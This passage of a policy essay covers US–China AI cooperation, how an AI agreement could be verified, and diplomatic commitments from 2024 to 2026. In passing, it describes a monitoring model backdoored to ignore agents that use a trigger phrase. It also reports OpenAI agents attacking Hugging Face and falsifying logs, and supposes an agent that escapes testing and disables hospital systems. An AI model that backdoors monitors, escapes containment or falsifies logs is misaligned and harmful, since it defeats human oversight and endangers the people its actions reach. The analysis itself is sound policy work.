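Bucknall and colleagues conclude that cooperation is less difficult on verification research and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not advise avoiding the latter two. They call their ratings preliminary. The ratings rest on expert judgement because nobody has measured how much past AI projects helped a rival. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution. The scale has no numbers, so readers cannot tell how much worse "moderate" is than "minimal", or whether one moderate risk outweighs two smaller ones.

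Their reasoning also suggests that a project's specific topic often matters more than its general area. Protocols are rated a minimal risk for revealing secrets partly because the partners can avoid sensitive topics. Evaluations limited to bias and translation could also avoid revealing most secrets, while a detailed protocol for protecting military AI systems could reveal a great deal. Standards for guarding a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are an intermediate case. Two countries could agree on general security methods, but if they discussed past security failures, each might learn how to steal the other's models.

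The four areas do not include training methods such as RLHF, which are the clearest case of spillover. The ranking therefore gives little guidance on research to make models more obedient or less deceptive, which many safety researchers would consider the most valuable kind of safety work.

Bucknall and colleagues also didn't try to estimate benefits. A protocol that repeats common knowledge gives away little, but it may also prevent few accidents. Suppose a joint standard is worth 1 to each side, while joint tests are worth 10 to the leading state and 14 to its rival. At a *k* of 0.5, the leading state would value the standard at 0.5 and the tests at 3, so it would do better to choose the tests, even though they are riskier. The ranking is a reasonable guide to where suspicious governments could start, but they can't use it to find where cooperation would do the most good.

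### Why the trailing state may refuse

The trailing state gains more in the example, but it also has reasons to refuse, including the risk of dependence. If its companies and hospitals built their systems around an American monitoring service, the United States could later cut off access or stop sending updates. American controls on chip exports give China good reason to take this risk seriously. Publicly available software reduces the risk because users can keep and modify their own copies. Government institutes from several countries used such software, developed in Britain and Singapore, in a joint testing exercise.

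The receiving state may also fear that a safety tool contains a hidden flaw, as Pakistani officials suspected of American nuclear locks. This suspicion is even harder to remove with AI. Engineers can read ordinary software line by line, but a model consists of billions of numbers, and no known method reliably reveals everything it will do. Someone could train a monitoring model to ignore any agent that used a particular phrase, and the receiving state might never try that phrase in its tests.

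As with the locks, the receiving state could ask for instructions and build its own monitor, but the instructions would reveal more about how the leading state trains models. Joint testing would also let foreigners learn which tricks make the trailing state's models misbehave.

The trailing state may also suspect that safety rules are meant to keep it behind. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, which reduced radioactive fallout. All three already had nuclear weapons and could keep testing underground, while China had not yet tested its first bomb. The Chinese government denounced the treaty as a fraud intended to stop China and other countries from strengthening their defences.

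China's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, claims an equal right for all countries to develop AI and opposes the use of technological monopolies to hold others back. American export controls on advanced chips make this concern reasonable, because their explicit purpose is to protect an American advantage in AI. When the United States also proposes limits on dangerous AI, Chinese officials can't easily tell which limits are for safety and which are for keeping its lead.

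Western governments have similar suspicions about China. World Trade Organization rules require countries to use international technical standards in place of domestic ones. Bucknall and colleagues report that China has used this requirement to make foreign companies follow standards that Chinese firms had largely promoted and that favoured those firms. They consider such misuse the exception, and say that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

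Whether a rule freezes the gap depends on how the two sides write it:

| Rule | Likely effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Each state stops at its present level | Freezes the gap |
| Neither may go beyond the leading state's present level | Lets the trailing state catch up |
| A developer must show that a model is safe before building a stronger one | Favours the state with better safety methods, probably the leading one |
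| Each state reserves the same share of its chips for safety work | Leaves the ratio of remaining chips unchanged |
| Each state reserves the same number of chips for safety work | Favours the state with more chips |

The last rule could be very unequal, although it sounds fair. If the United States has 70 units of computing capacity and China has 10, reserving 5 units each would take 7 per cent of the American total and half of the Chinese one. China would find the third rule easier to accept if the United States shared the methods needed to show that a model was safe, but that would revive the American worry about helping a rival. A common ceiling would best address the Chinese suspicion, but American officials would have to accept that China would eventually catch up.

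## Why checking compliance exposes secrets

Most limits that the United States and China might agree on, including a common ceiling on AI, would need inspectors. Inspectors who can tell whether a state is cheating usually learn other things about it too. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

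Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation for arms races, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, cannot be the whole explanation, because a state can show that it is honest by letting the other side inspect it. If inspection had no other effect, a deal would always be possible, however much a state could gain by cheating. Perfect inspection would reveal the cheating at once, leaving the other side no worse off than if it had never made a deal.

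Inspectors who search a base for banned missiles also learn how to attack the base, and their government can't convincingly promise to ignore what they learned. Inspection must therefore be thorough enough to deter cheating, but reveal so little that the inspecting state still prefers the deal to exploiting what it knows. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

### An invented example

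Let *t* be the intensity of inspection, from 0 for none to 1 for total access, and suppose that it equals the chance of catching a cheat. The inspected state gets 4 from complying honestly, 10 from cheating undetected, and 0 if it is caught or if there is no deal. It complies if

10(1 − *t*) ≤ 4, or *t* ≥ 0.6.

Inspection also costs this state 8*t*² in lost security, whether it cheats or not. It will sign only if that loss is no greater than the 4 it gets from the deal:

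8*t*² ≤ 4, or *t* ≤ 0.71.

A deal is possible at any inspection intensity between 0.6 and about 0.71. If the state has more to hide and loses 12*t*², it will accept inspection only up to about 0.58. That is below the 0.6 needed to keep it from cheating, so there is no deal.

Unequal technology can put either state in this second position. A leading state has methods that its rival would like to copy, so foreign inspectors in its laboratories can do it more damage than its own inspectors could do to the rival. A trailing state may have weaknesses to hide, and the leading state has better means of exploiting them. In 1946, for example, the Soviet Union relied on the United States not knowing where its uranium and factories were. Cheating is also more rewarding when a lead might become decisive, so inspections need to be more intensive.

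| Situation | Gain from undetected cheating | Security loss | Inspection needed | Inspection accepted | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 8*t*² | 0.60 | 0.71 | Yes |
| More to hide | 10 | 12*t*² | 0.60 | 0.58 | No |
| Cheating could be decisive | 20 | 8*t*² | 0.80 | 0.71 | No |
| More to hide, but a less important limit | 8 | 12*t*² | 0.50 | 0.58 | Yes |
| More to hide, but satellites already catch 40% of cheats | 10 | 12*t*² | 0.33 | 0.58 | Yes |

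The last two rows show ways to avoid this problem. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because secretly building a few more would matter less. States can also limit things they can watch from outside.

The example is simpler than the published model, in which the two states bargain repeatedly and the inspecting state may attack. Only one state can arm in that model, but Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both can.

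### Battleships, palaces and missiles

Between the world wars the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on aircraft were harder to check because a factory making civilian planes could soon switch to bombers. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused them. The British Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. British ministers also worried that inspections would make France stop believing their promise to defend it.

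When a state obstructs inspectors, it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether it is protecting its leader or hiding weapons. Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors throughout the 1990s, although it had suspended its banned programmes by 1996. Almost all the obstruction involved Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which hid the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

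During the Cold War the superpowers mostly limited weapons they could count by satellite. Satellites could miss medium-range missiles on mobile launchers, so a ban on them required inspectors. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories. They later proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was banned without revealing how the permitted ones were built. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987.

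The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure reflects the cases' importance but doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The Iraqi evidence is the most direct, because captured tapes record Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

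### Objections

Debs and Monteiro doubt that inspectors could have proved that Iraq had no weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman reply that they could have done so with enough inspectors, and that an American-led team did prove it after the invasion. That team worked in an occupied country, so its success shows that a full search was possible, but not that any government would have permitted one.

A more basic objection is that inspection matters less than intentions. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, doubts that hostile states will ever limit weapons they consider critical to their aims, and argues that American governments tend to overlook violations to keep an agreement alive. If that is true, catching a cheat achieves little. Coe and Vaynman's model, by contrast, assumes that the other side will punish any cheating it detects. Perry World House's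 *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the milder point that both sides must be open to a deal before it is worth working out how to enforce one. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that governments also use these negotiations to gain an advantage. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government seeking superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, through a deal.

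The political scientist Nancy Gallagher thinks politics, rather than the capability of instruments, determines how much verification is enough. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, illustrates this with the test-ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. No seismologist had worked out either number. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the only ones that needed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman believe domestic politics is an obstacle only because the trade-off stops each side from accepting inspections that would satisfy the other's hawks. This seems too simple. In the example, the threshold of 0.6 follows from payoffs that everyone knows, but real governments don't know them, and an opponent of a deal can always ask for a little more certainty.

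Vaynman gives politics a larger role in her later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). According to the New Books Network's summary, she argues that uncertainty caused by political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

### What an AI agreement would have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, gives the fullest technical account of how to check an AI agreement. It covers work that uses thousands of AI chips for months. For the work a state declares, inspectors would have to confirm that it trained and ran its models as claimed, and that the models have the required properties, such as a safe score on a test for weapons knowledge. They would also have to confirm that known data centres were doing no undeclared work and that the state had no hidden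 data centres.

How much these checks expose depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe examine how a technology's mix of civilian and military uses affects cooperation. Daley takes two of their examples, a missile silo and a fermenter. The silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise, while the fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons and stands among unrelated trade secrets. He places AI data centres somewhere between the two. They are big and use a lot of electricity, but one building may serve both a chatbot company and an intelligence agency.

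| What is checked | Main methods | What else the other side might learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Production records, video tours, inspections | Total computing capacity and where it is short | Inspections possible now |
| **Hidden data centres** | Satellites, intelligence, whistleblowers | Little from satellites, but a search may expose military sites | Works for large sites, often not for small ones |
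| **Training runs** | Network taps, power sensors, repeating samples of the work | Training methods and the pace of research | Designs and small pilots |
| **Deployed models** | Safety tests, proofs of which model gave an answer | What unreleased models can do | Partial proofs, no agreed test of danger |

For the United States, the most sensitive row is probably training runs, because its companies' methods are part of its lead. China may be more worried about the chip count. A full list of its chips would show how many advanced ones it had obtained despite American export controls, and where tighter controls would hurt most.

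The United States is also more open than China. Analysts can find many American data centres from building permits and company documents, so China needs fewer inspectors to watch the United States than the United States needs to watch China. During the Cold War, a similar imbalance led the Americans to favour inspections and the Soviets to resist them.

### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. They think governments could track new chips, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced ones and only three companies make the high-speed memory these chips need. They also think inspectors with constant access could control a known data centre, at least by switching it off. The weak point is finding chips that a state has already hidden.

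Epoch AI has located the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It was looking only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but smaller ones are hard to tell from ordinary buildings.

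This problem will get worse if developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer chips. An agreement would then have to cover smaller sites, which satellites can't pick out. States could no longer check compliance mostly from outside, and inspectors would need access to many more buildings, including military ones, for the kind of searches that Iraq refused.

Inspectors could start visiting known sites now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the options, rates data centre visits as currently deployable, though they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which include visiting at short notice and destroying sample chips to test them, are not yet feasible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests practising on American export controls. For example, an auditor could direct a live video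 tour of a foreign data centre to confirm that the chips are there, though even this is rated relatively invasive.

### Checking a training run without seeing it

Verification methods that reveal less would reduce the security loss in the example without reducing the chance of catching a cheat. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is optimistic that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

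*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most detailed designs. The design relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data. The same data always produce the same hash, any change to the data produces a different one, and nobody can practically recover the data from the hash. A device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world would compute hashes of all the traffic and send only those to the other side, so the inspected state would keep the data itself.

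Later the other side would pick some of the hashes and demand the matching data. The inspected state would send the data to a sealed computing facility, which would repeat the work and report whether the results matched. If the inspected state has falsified a fraction *p* of its records and the other side checks *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

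If one record in 1,000 is false, it takes 3,200 checks to have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks is the same however much traffic there is.

The two states would not have to trust the same processor. An optical splitter on the outgoing line would let the inspected state read everything the other side receives and confirm that it contains only hashes. This matters because the leading state's companies design most of the best chips. A trailing state that relied on security features inside those chips would have the same worry about backdoors that Pakistani officials had about American nuclear locks.

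The gateway still has gaps. It is meant to stop a state from sending out the results of secret work, but it can't stop the work itself. Someone would have to guard the building against hidden transmitters. Repeating an AI calculation does not always give exactly the same answer, which leaves some room to hide things. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design and think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

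Power meters are another way to look for undeclared work, since busy chips use more electricity. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates how much such readings can establish, but one of its main inputs is estimated from chip physics and has not yet been measured. A verifier could reduce the uncertainty by repeating the declared work on its own machines, but without a sealed facility, this would give the verifier access to work it was not supposed to see.

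Cryptographers have made some progress on checking deployed models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way for a customer to detect that a company has answered with a substantially different model from the one it promised, but the method does not cover training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) covers fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, by having the customer recompute selected pieces of the work in protected memory. Both methods were designed for customers checking a supplier, and a government trying to deceive another would have far more resources than a supplier.

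Proving which model is running does not prove that it is safe. Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that there is no comparable way to detect harmful AI behaviour in advance, and that methods for reading a model's internal workings do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

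### From one rack to a data centre

In 2025 Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually have six largely independent ways to check an agreement: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. The last three need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose loyal staff and trained them to lie. A state could probably get around the first three until engineers had made substantial progress.

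Some of that engineering has begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes two projects under way in 2026. Amodo is building a pilot system that taps the network of one rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats the work. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers so that a government-funded team can try to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and is supposed to publish failures as well as successes. Amodo is describing its own field and gives no results. Cankaya and colleagues want their gateway to work for data centres with around 100,000 chips, so even a successful test on one rack would leave much unproven.

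Better tools may not make a deal easier, because, Daley argues, the AI systems that detect a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking reports. A series of hashes and power readings might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are, and a rival could store the data until it had a better model to analyse them. The inspected state would then restrict access, the other side would become less certain of its compliance, and that side's politicians would demand more intrusive checks. Daley proposes that the two sides measure what each method leaks before they adopt it. Researchers have done this for six narrow tasks, but not for a whole agreement facing a hostile state.

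A check also comes too late if it uncovers a forbidden training run after the state has finished and copied the model, so Daley wants monitoring to continue during training. He also assumes that neither state expects a small lead to become permanent. If the leading state did expect that, monitoring would weaken its advantage by giving its rival early warning, and it would have no reason to accept monitoring even if nothing else were exposed.

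## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, the United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI, to warn each other of serious AI incidents and to keep people in charge of certain military decisions. Both governments published some of these commitments. The only evidence for others is what American officials said in speeches and interviews. The two countries have not agreed to any AI inspections, or to any limit on how capable their models may become.

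| Date and place | Agreement or announcement | Record |
|---|---|---|
| **May 2024, Geneva** | First government talks on AI, no agreement | Separate accounts by both governments |
| **November 2024, Lima** | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written accounts by both governments |
| **May 2026, Beijing** | A government dialogue on AI | Chinese foreign ministry briefing, American remarks |
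| **September 2026, Washington** | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | Written texts from both governments |
| **10 November 2026, New York** | An expected exchange of testing practices | American speech |
| **19 November 2026, Shenzhen** | Human involvement in major military actions | American television interview the next day |
| **19 November 2026, Shenzhen** | "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump's remarks to reporters the next day |

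None of these is a treaty, and none includes a penalty or a way to check that the other side is complying.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, chaired the meeting with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council. China also sent officials from its science, industry, planning and internet agencies.

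At their Geneva meeting on AI, the United States and China reached very limited consensus and no agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI*. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. No second round took place before Biden left office. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites the meeting as a reason to send senior officials and real technical experts together.

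In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The promise covers only the final order, so an AI system could still detect an apparent attack, judge it to be real and recommend a strike. It also required little change from the United States, which had adopted a similar rule for its own forces in 2022. Neither side had to reveal anything about its AI or worry about which was ahead.

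### The dialogue and the incident channel

Talks resumed under President Trump. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026), confirming what US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said.

The first session took place in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. It was part of a regular round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's chief trade negotiator, led the Chinese one. The AI talks had therefore moved from diplomats to economic officials, who meet often and have direct access to their leaders. This makes it easier to keep the talks going, but they may now also depend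 on trade relations and could collapse if the current trade truce does. The truce ends on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

At the end of Xi's visit, each government published its own text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both passages on AI, which are almost identical.

| | American text, 25 September | Chinese text, 26 September |
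|---|---|---|
| **Name** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| **Definition of an incident** | None | None |

The American and Chinese texts differ most obviously in what they call the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and has renamed AI "super intelligence". The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and the Chinese text keeps "AI". The American text uses the new term for all AI, including today's chatbots, so the two governments have not agreed on anything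 specific to superintelligence as researchers use the word.

The more important gap is that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By mid-November the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

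Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Such a high threshold could exclude accidents that a laboratory contained in time, which might be the ones other laboratories could learn the most from.

Neither side seems to have treated the AI dialogue as the main purpose of the visit. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists it seventh of eight results. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that talks must not "drift toward global governance". He thought the United States could discuss AI with China without accepting international rules for it.

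### How runaway agents changed the agenda

Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the attack did not cause the talks. But the attack and the breach of the Australian health data portal gave officials concrete problems to work on. The May announcement was about AI in general, while the September texts include a channel for incidents.

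Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an AI agent's intrusion into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure was not a deliberate attack.

Suppose a Chinese company's agent escapes from a test and shuts down an American hospital's computers. The hospital can see that the intrusion came from China, but it can't tell whether a spy agency or a software fault caused it. The Hugging Face agents falsified logs, so even the technical evidence might be misleading. If the Chinese government calls to say it was an accident, American officials have to consider that it would say the same after a deliberate attack. To be convincing, the call would have to come early and include something useful, such as the addresses the agent was using or a way to stop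 it.

A government can give such a warning only if it knows about the accident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring their large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and assign technical staff to handle the warnings. He thinks an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources is likely to trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm.

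Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. This distinction would help decide who takes the call, though officials may not know at first which kind of incident it is. She thinks news of any incident affecting the systems that control nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

Reporting is riskier for the United States in one respect, because its companies are more likely to have advanced unreleased models that a report would expose. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, but only if both sides protect the sensitive information shared through it.

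### Testing practices and the November talks

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit, that he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government's September text mentions testing, so the exchange on testing is so far an American expectation.

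How much such an exchange would reveal depends on its detail. The two sides could tell each other which dangers their developers test for and at what point a bad result delays a release. This would reveal little but might still expose a gap in one country's precautions. Exchanging the actual tests for weapons knowledge, or the best methods for drawing out a model's full capabilities, would carry the risks that Bucknall and colleagues found in joint evaluations. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend a modest exchange of technical practices, without formal negotiations, on cybersecurity, misuse of AI for weapons and reliability failures. They would leave out export controls, policy on open models and access to American models.

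Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a regional economic summit. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed the next session of the official AI dialogue for 27 November, eight days after the leaders met, and that they were again preparing for it through the trade talks. It is unclear whether the session took place or what it settled. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

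### What the leaders said about military AI

After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. Xi's remarks are compatible with Bessent's version but do not confirm it. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin approved a written declaration in Shenzhen, but its commitments concern nuclear weapons.

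Bessent also described two different rules in one sentence, saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". If a commander approves a mission by a swarm of armed drones, and the drones then choose their own targets, the commander has met the narrower rule, on major actions, because a person authorised the operation. The broader rule would also require a person to be involved in choosing each target. It might even prohibit the automatic guns that warships already use against incoming missiles, since the crew has only seconds to react. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which actions count as major and how much human involvement is enough.

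A person's approval may also be a weak safeguard. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He said the Chinese army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. An officer with ten seconds to accept or reject a recommendation is involved in the decision but has no time to check the recommendation.

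Compliance would be very hard to verify. A satellite can photograph a missile launcher, but it can't show whether an officer or a program approved the launch. A state could also comply in peacetime and then remove the human step with a software update when war began, which is when the understanding was meant to apply.

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September to expand the American military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*. Two Senate bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability have not passed. The new command would not breach the narrower rule as long as people approved its major operations.

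On the same day as Bessent's interview, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had also told Fox News that both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations, though not if these would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Without details of the guardrails, it is impossible to say whether they are a new commitment or another name for the dialogue, the incident channel and the military understanding.

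### Chips and remote access

While these talks went on, the United States kept restricting China's access to chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made slightly weaker versions for Chinese customers. The Trump administration has changed course several times. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, and that summer it allowed them again. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to approved customers in China.

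Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said they had ordered very few because they wanted to develop Chinese chips, which he thought were many years behind. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. If Bessent is right about the orders, American rules and China's pursuit of self-sufficiency now both limit the country's supply of these chips.

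Controls on shipments to China do not stop Chinese companies from renting American chips elsewhere in Asia, training a model there and downloading the result. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers. It also increased scrutiny of chip exports to several countries. According to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), the rule took effect on the day of the meeting.

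The timing was partly due to American politics. Nvidia's previous chief executive had resigned earlier in November over an affair with a woman who American intelligence believes is a Chinese spy, an accusation that China calls a smear. The administration then moved to close loopholes in the chip controls. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new rule. Bessent therefore leads both the AI talks with China and a department, the Treasury, that helped write the latest restriction on Chinese AI.

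Trump has since said that he wants to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, though he added that China would then make its own. He also said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he carries this out, Chinese companies would have fewer foreign data centres to rent computing capacity from.

### How officials on each side reconcile the two

Bessent treats safety and competition as separate subjects. He told CNBC that the United States is ahead and must stay ahead, but that keeping a person involved in major military operations has "nothing to do with competition". He is mostly right about the military understanding. A Chinese promise to have officers approve attacks does not change how good either country's models are. The leading state may even have more reason to want such a promise, because an army that is behind might otherwise give up human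 control to gain speed.

The separation is less convincing for testing practices, which can help a rival improve its models. It is also hard to maintain when each side sees the other's technology as the danger. In the same interview, Bessent said that AI-based attacks came from Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. An American lead may help against hackers who use Chinese models, but it does not protect against American models that escape their tests.

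Chinese officials object to the restrictions but have not made the talks conditional on their removal. On 17 November Guo called the American measures "economic coercion" and said they went against the two countries' common understandings. Two days later the commerce ministry said it firmly opposed recent American restrictions but hoped to strengthen communication, according to Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*. Foreign minister Wang Yi had just called for more cooperation on AI while opposing the tendency to turn such subjects into security issues, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). Beijing's account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chip controls.

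Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, thinks the United States wants the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). This is a fair description of the American position, and Bessent would probably agree with it. At Reykjavik, Reagan offered to share a missile shield, but Gorbachev could cite American export controls as evidence that he never would. Bessent has avoided that contradiction by not offering to share any technology. But this also means China gets little in return for limits that the United States might want later.

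### What the lead does to the talks

Experts differ on how the American lead affects the dialogue. Chan told the news agency AFP that Trump's confidence in the lead gives him more leeway to approve discussions. A president who thought China was about to overtake the United States might fear that talks would slow down the United States rather than China. Chris McGuire sees the narrow lead as an obstacle. Both views can be right, because a lead large enough to make Trump comfortable with talking can still be so small that neither government is willing to give anything away.

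Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July (Asia Times, 2026). This is weak evidence of American motives, since these commentators had an interest in making China look strong. Trump said in November that the United States was leading "by a lot", and American models also scored higher in the published tests.

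Trump's behaviour suggests that his view of the American lead only partly explains what happened. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead. Two months later he announced joint guardrails while still claiming a large lead. According to a National Public Radio report carried by KJZZ, he was also under pressure from a growing number of technology outages in the United States, which led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Fear of accidents may have contributed more to the change than any new estimate of the lead.

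The lead seems to affect what the governments discuss more than whether they meet. An incident channel and a rule about human approval barely affect the lead, and the governments have made progress on both. Chips, access to models and limits on development would affect it directly, and no joint announcement covers them. Chan thinks a grand bargain or arms control treaty on AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal is for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

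Some analysts think even this favours China. Kuo Yu-jen, who directs a research institute in Taiwan, said Xi's goal was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". A trailing state could benefit from delay if it expected to catch up. But the United States has continued to tighten its chip rules during the talks, and its companies have continued to develop new models, so the talks do not seem to have slowed the leading side. They would help China more if American officials began to withhold restrictions to protect the dialogue. The November rule is evidence that this has not happened yet.

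### Scientists and unofficial talks

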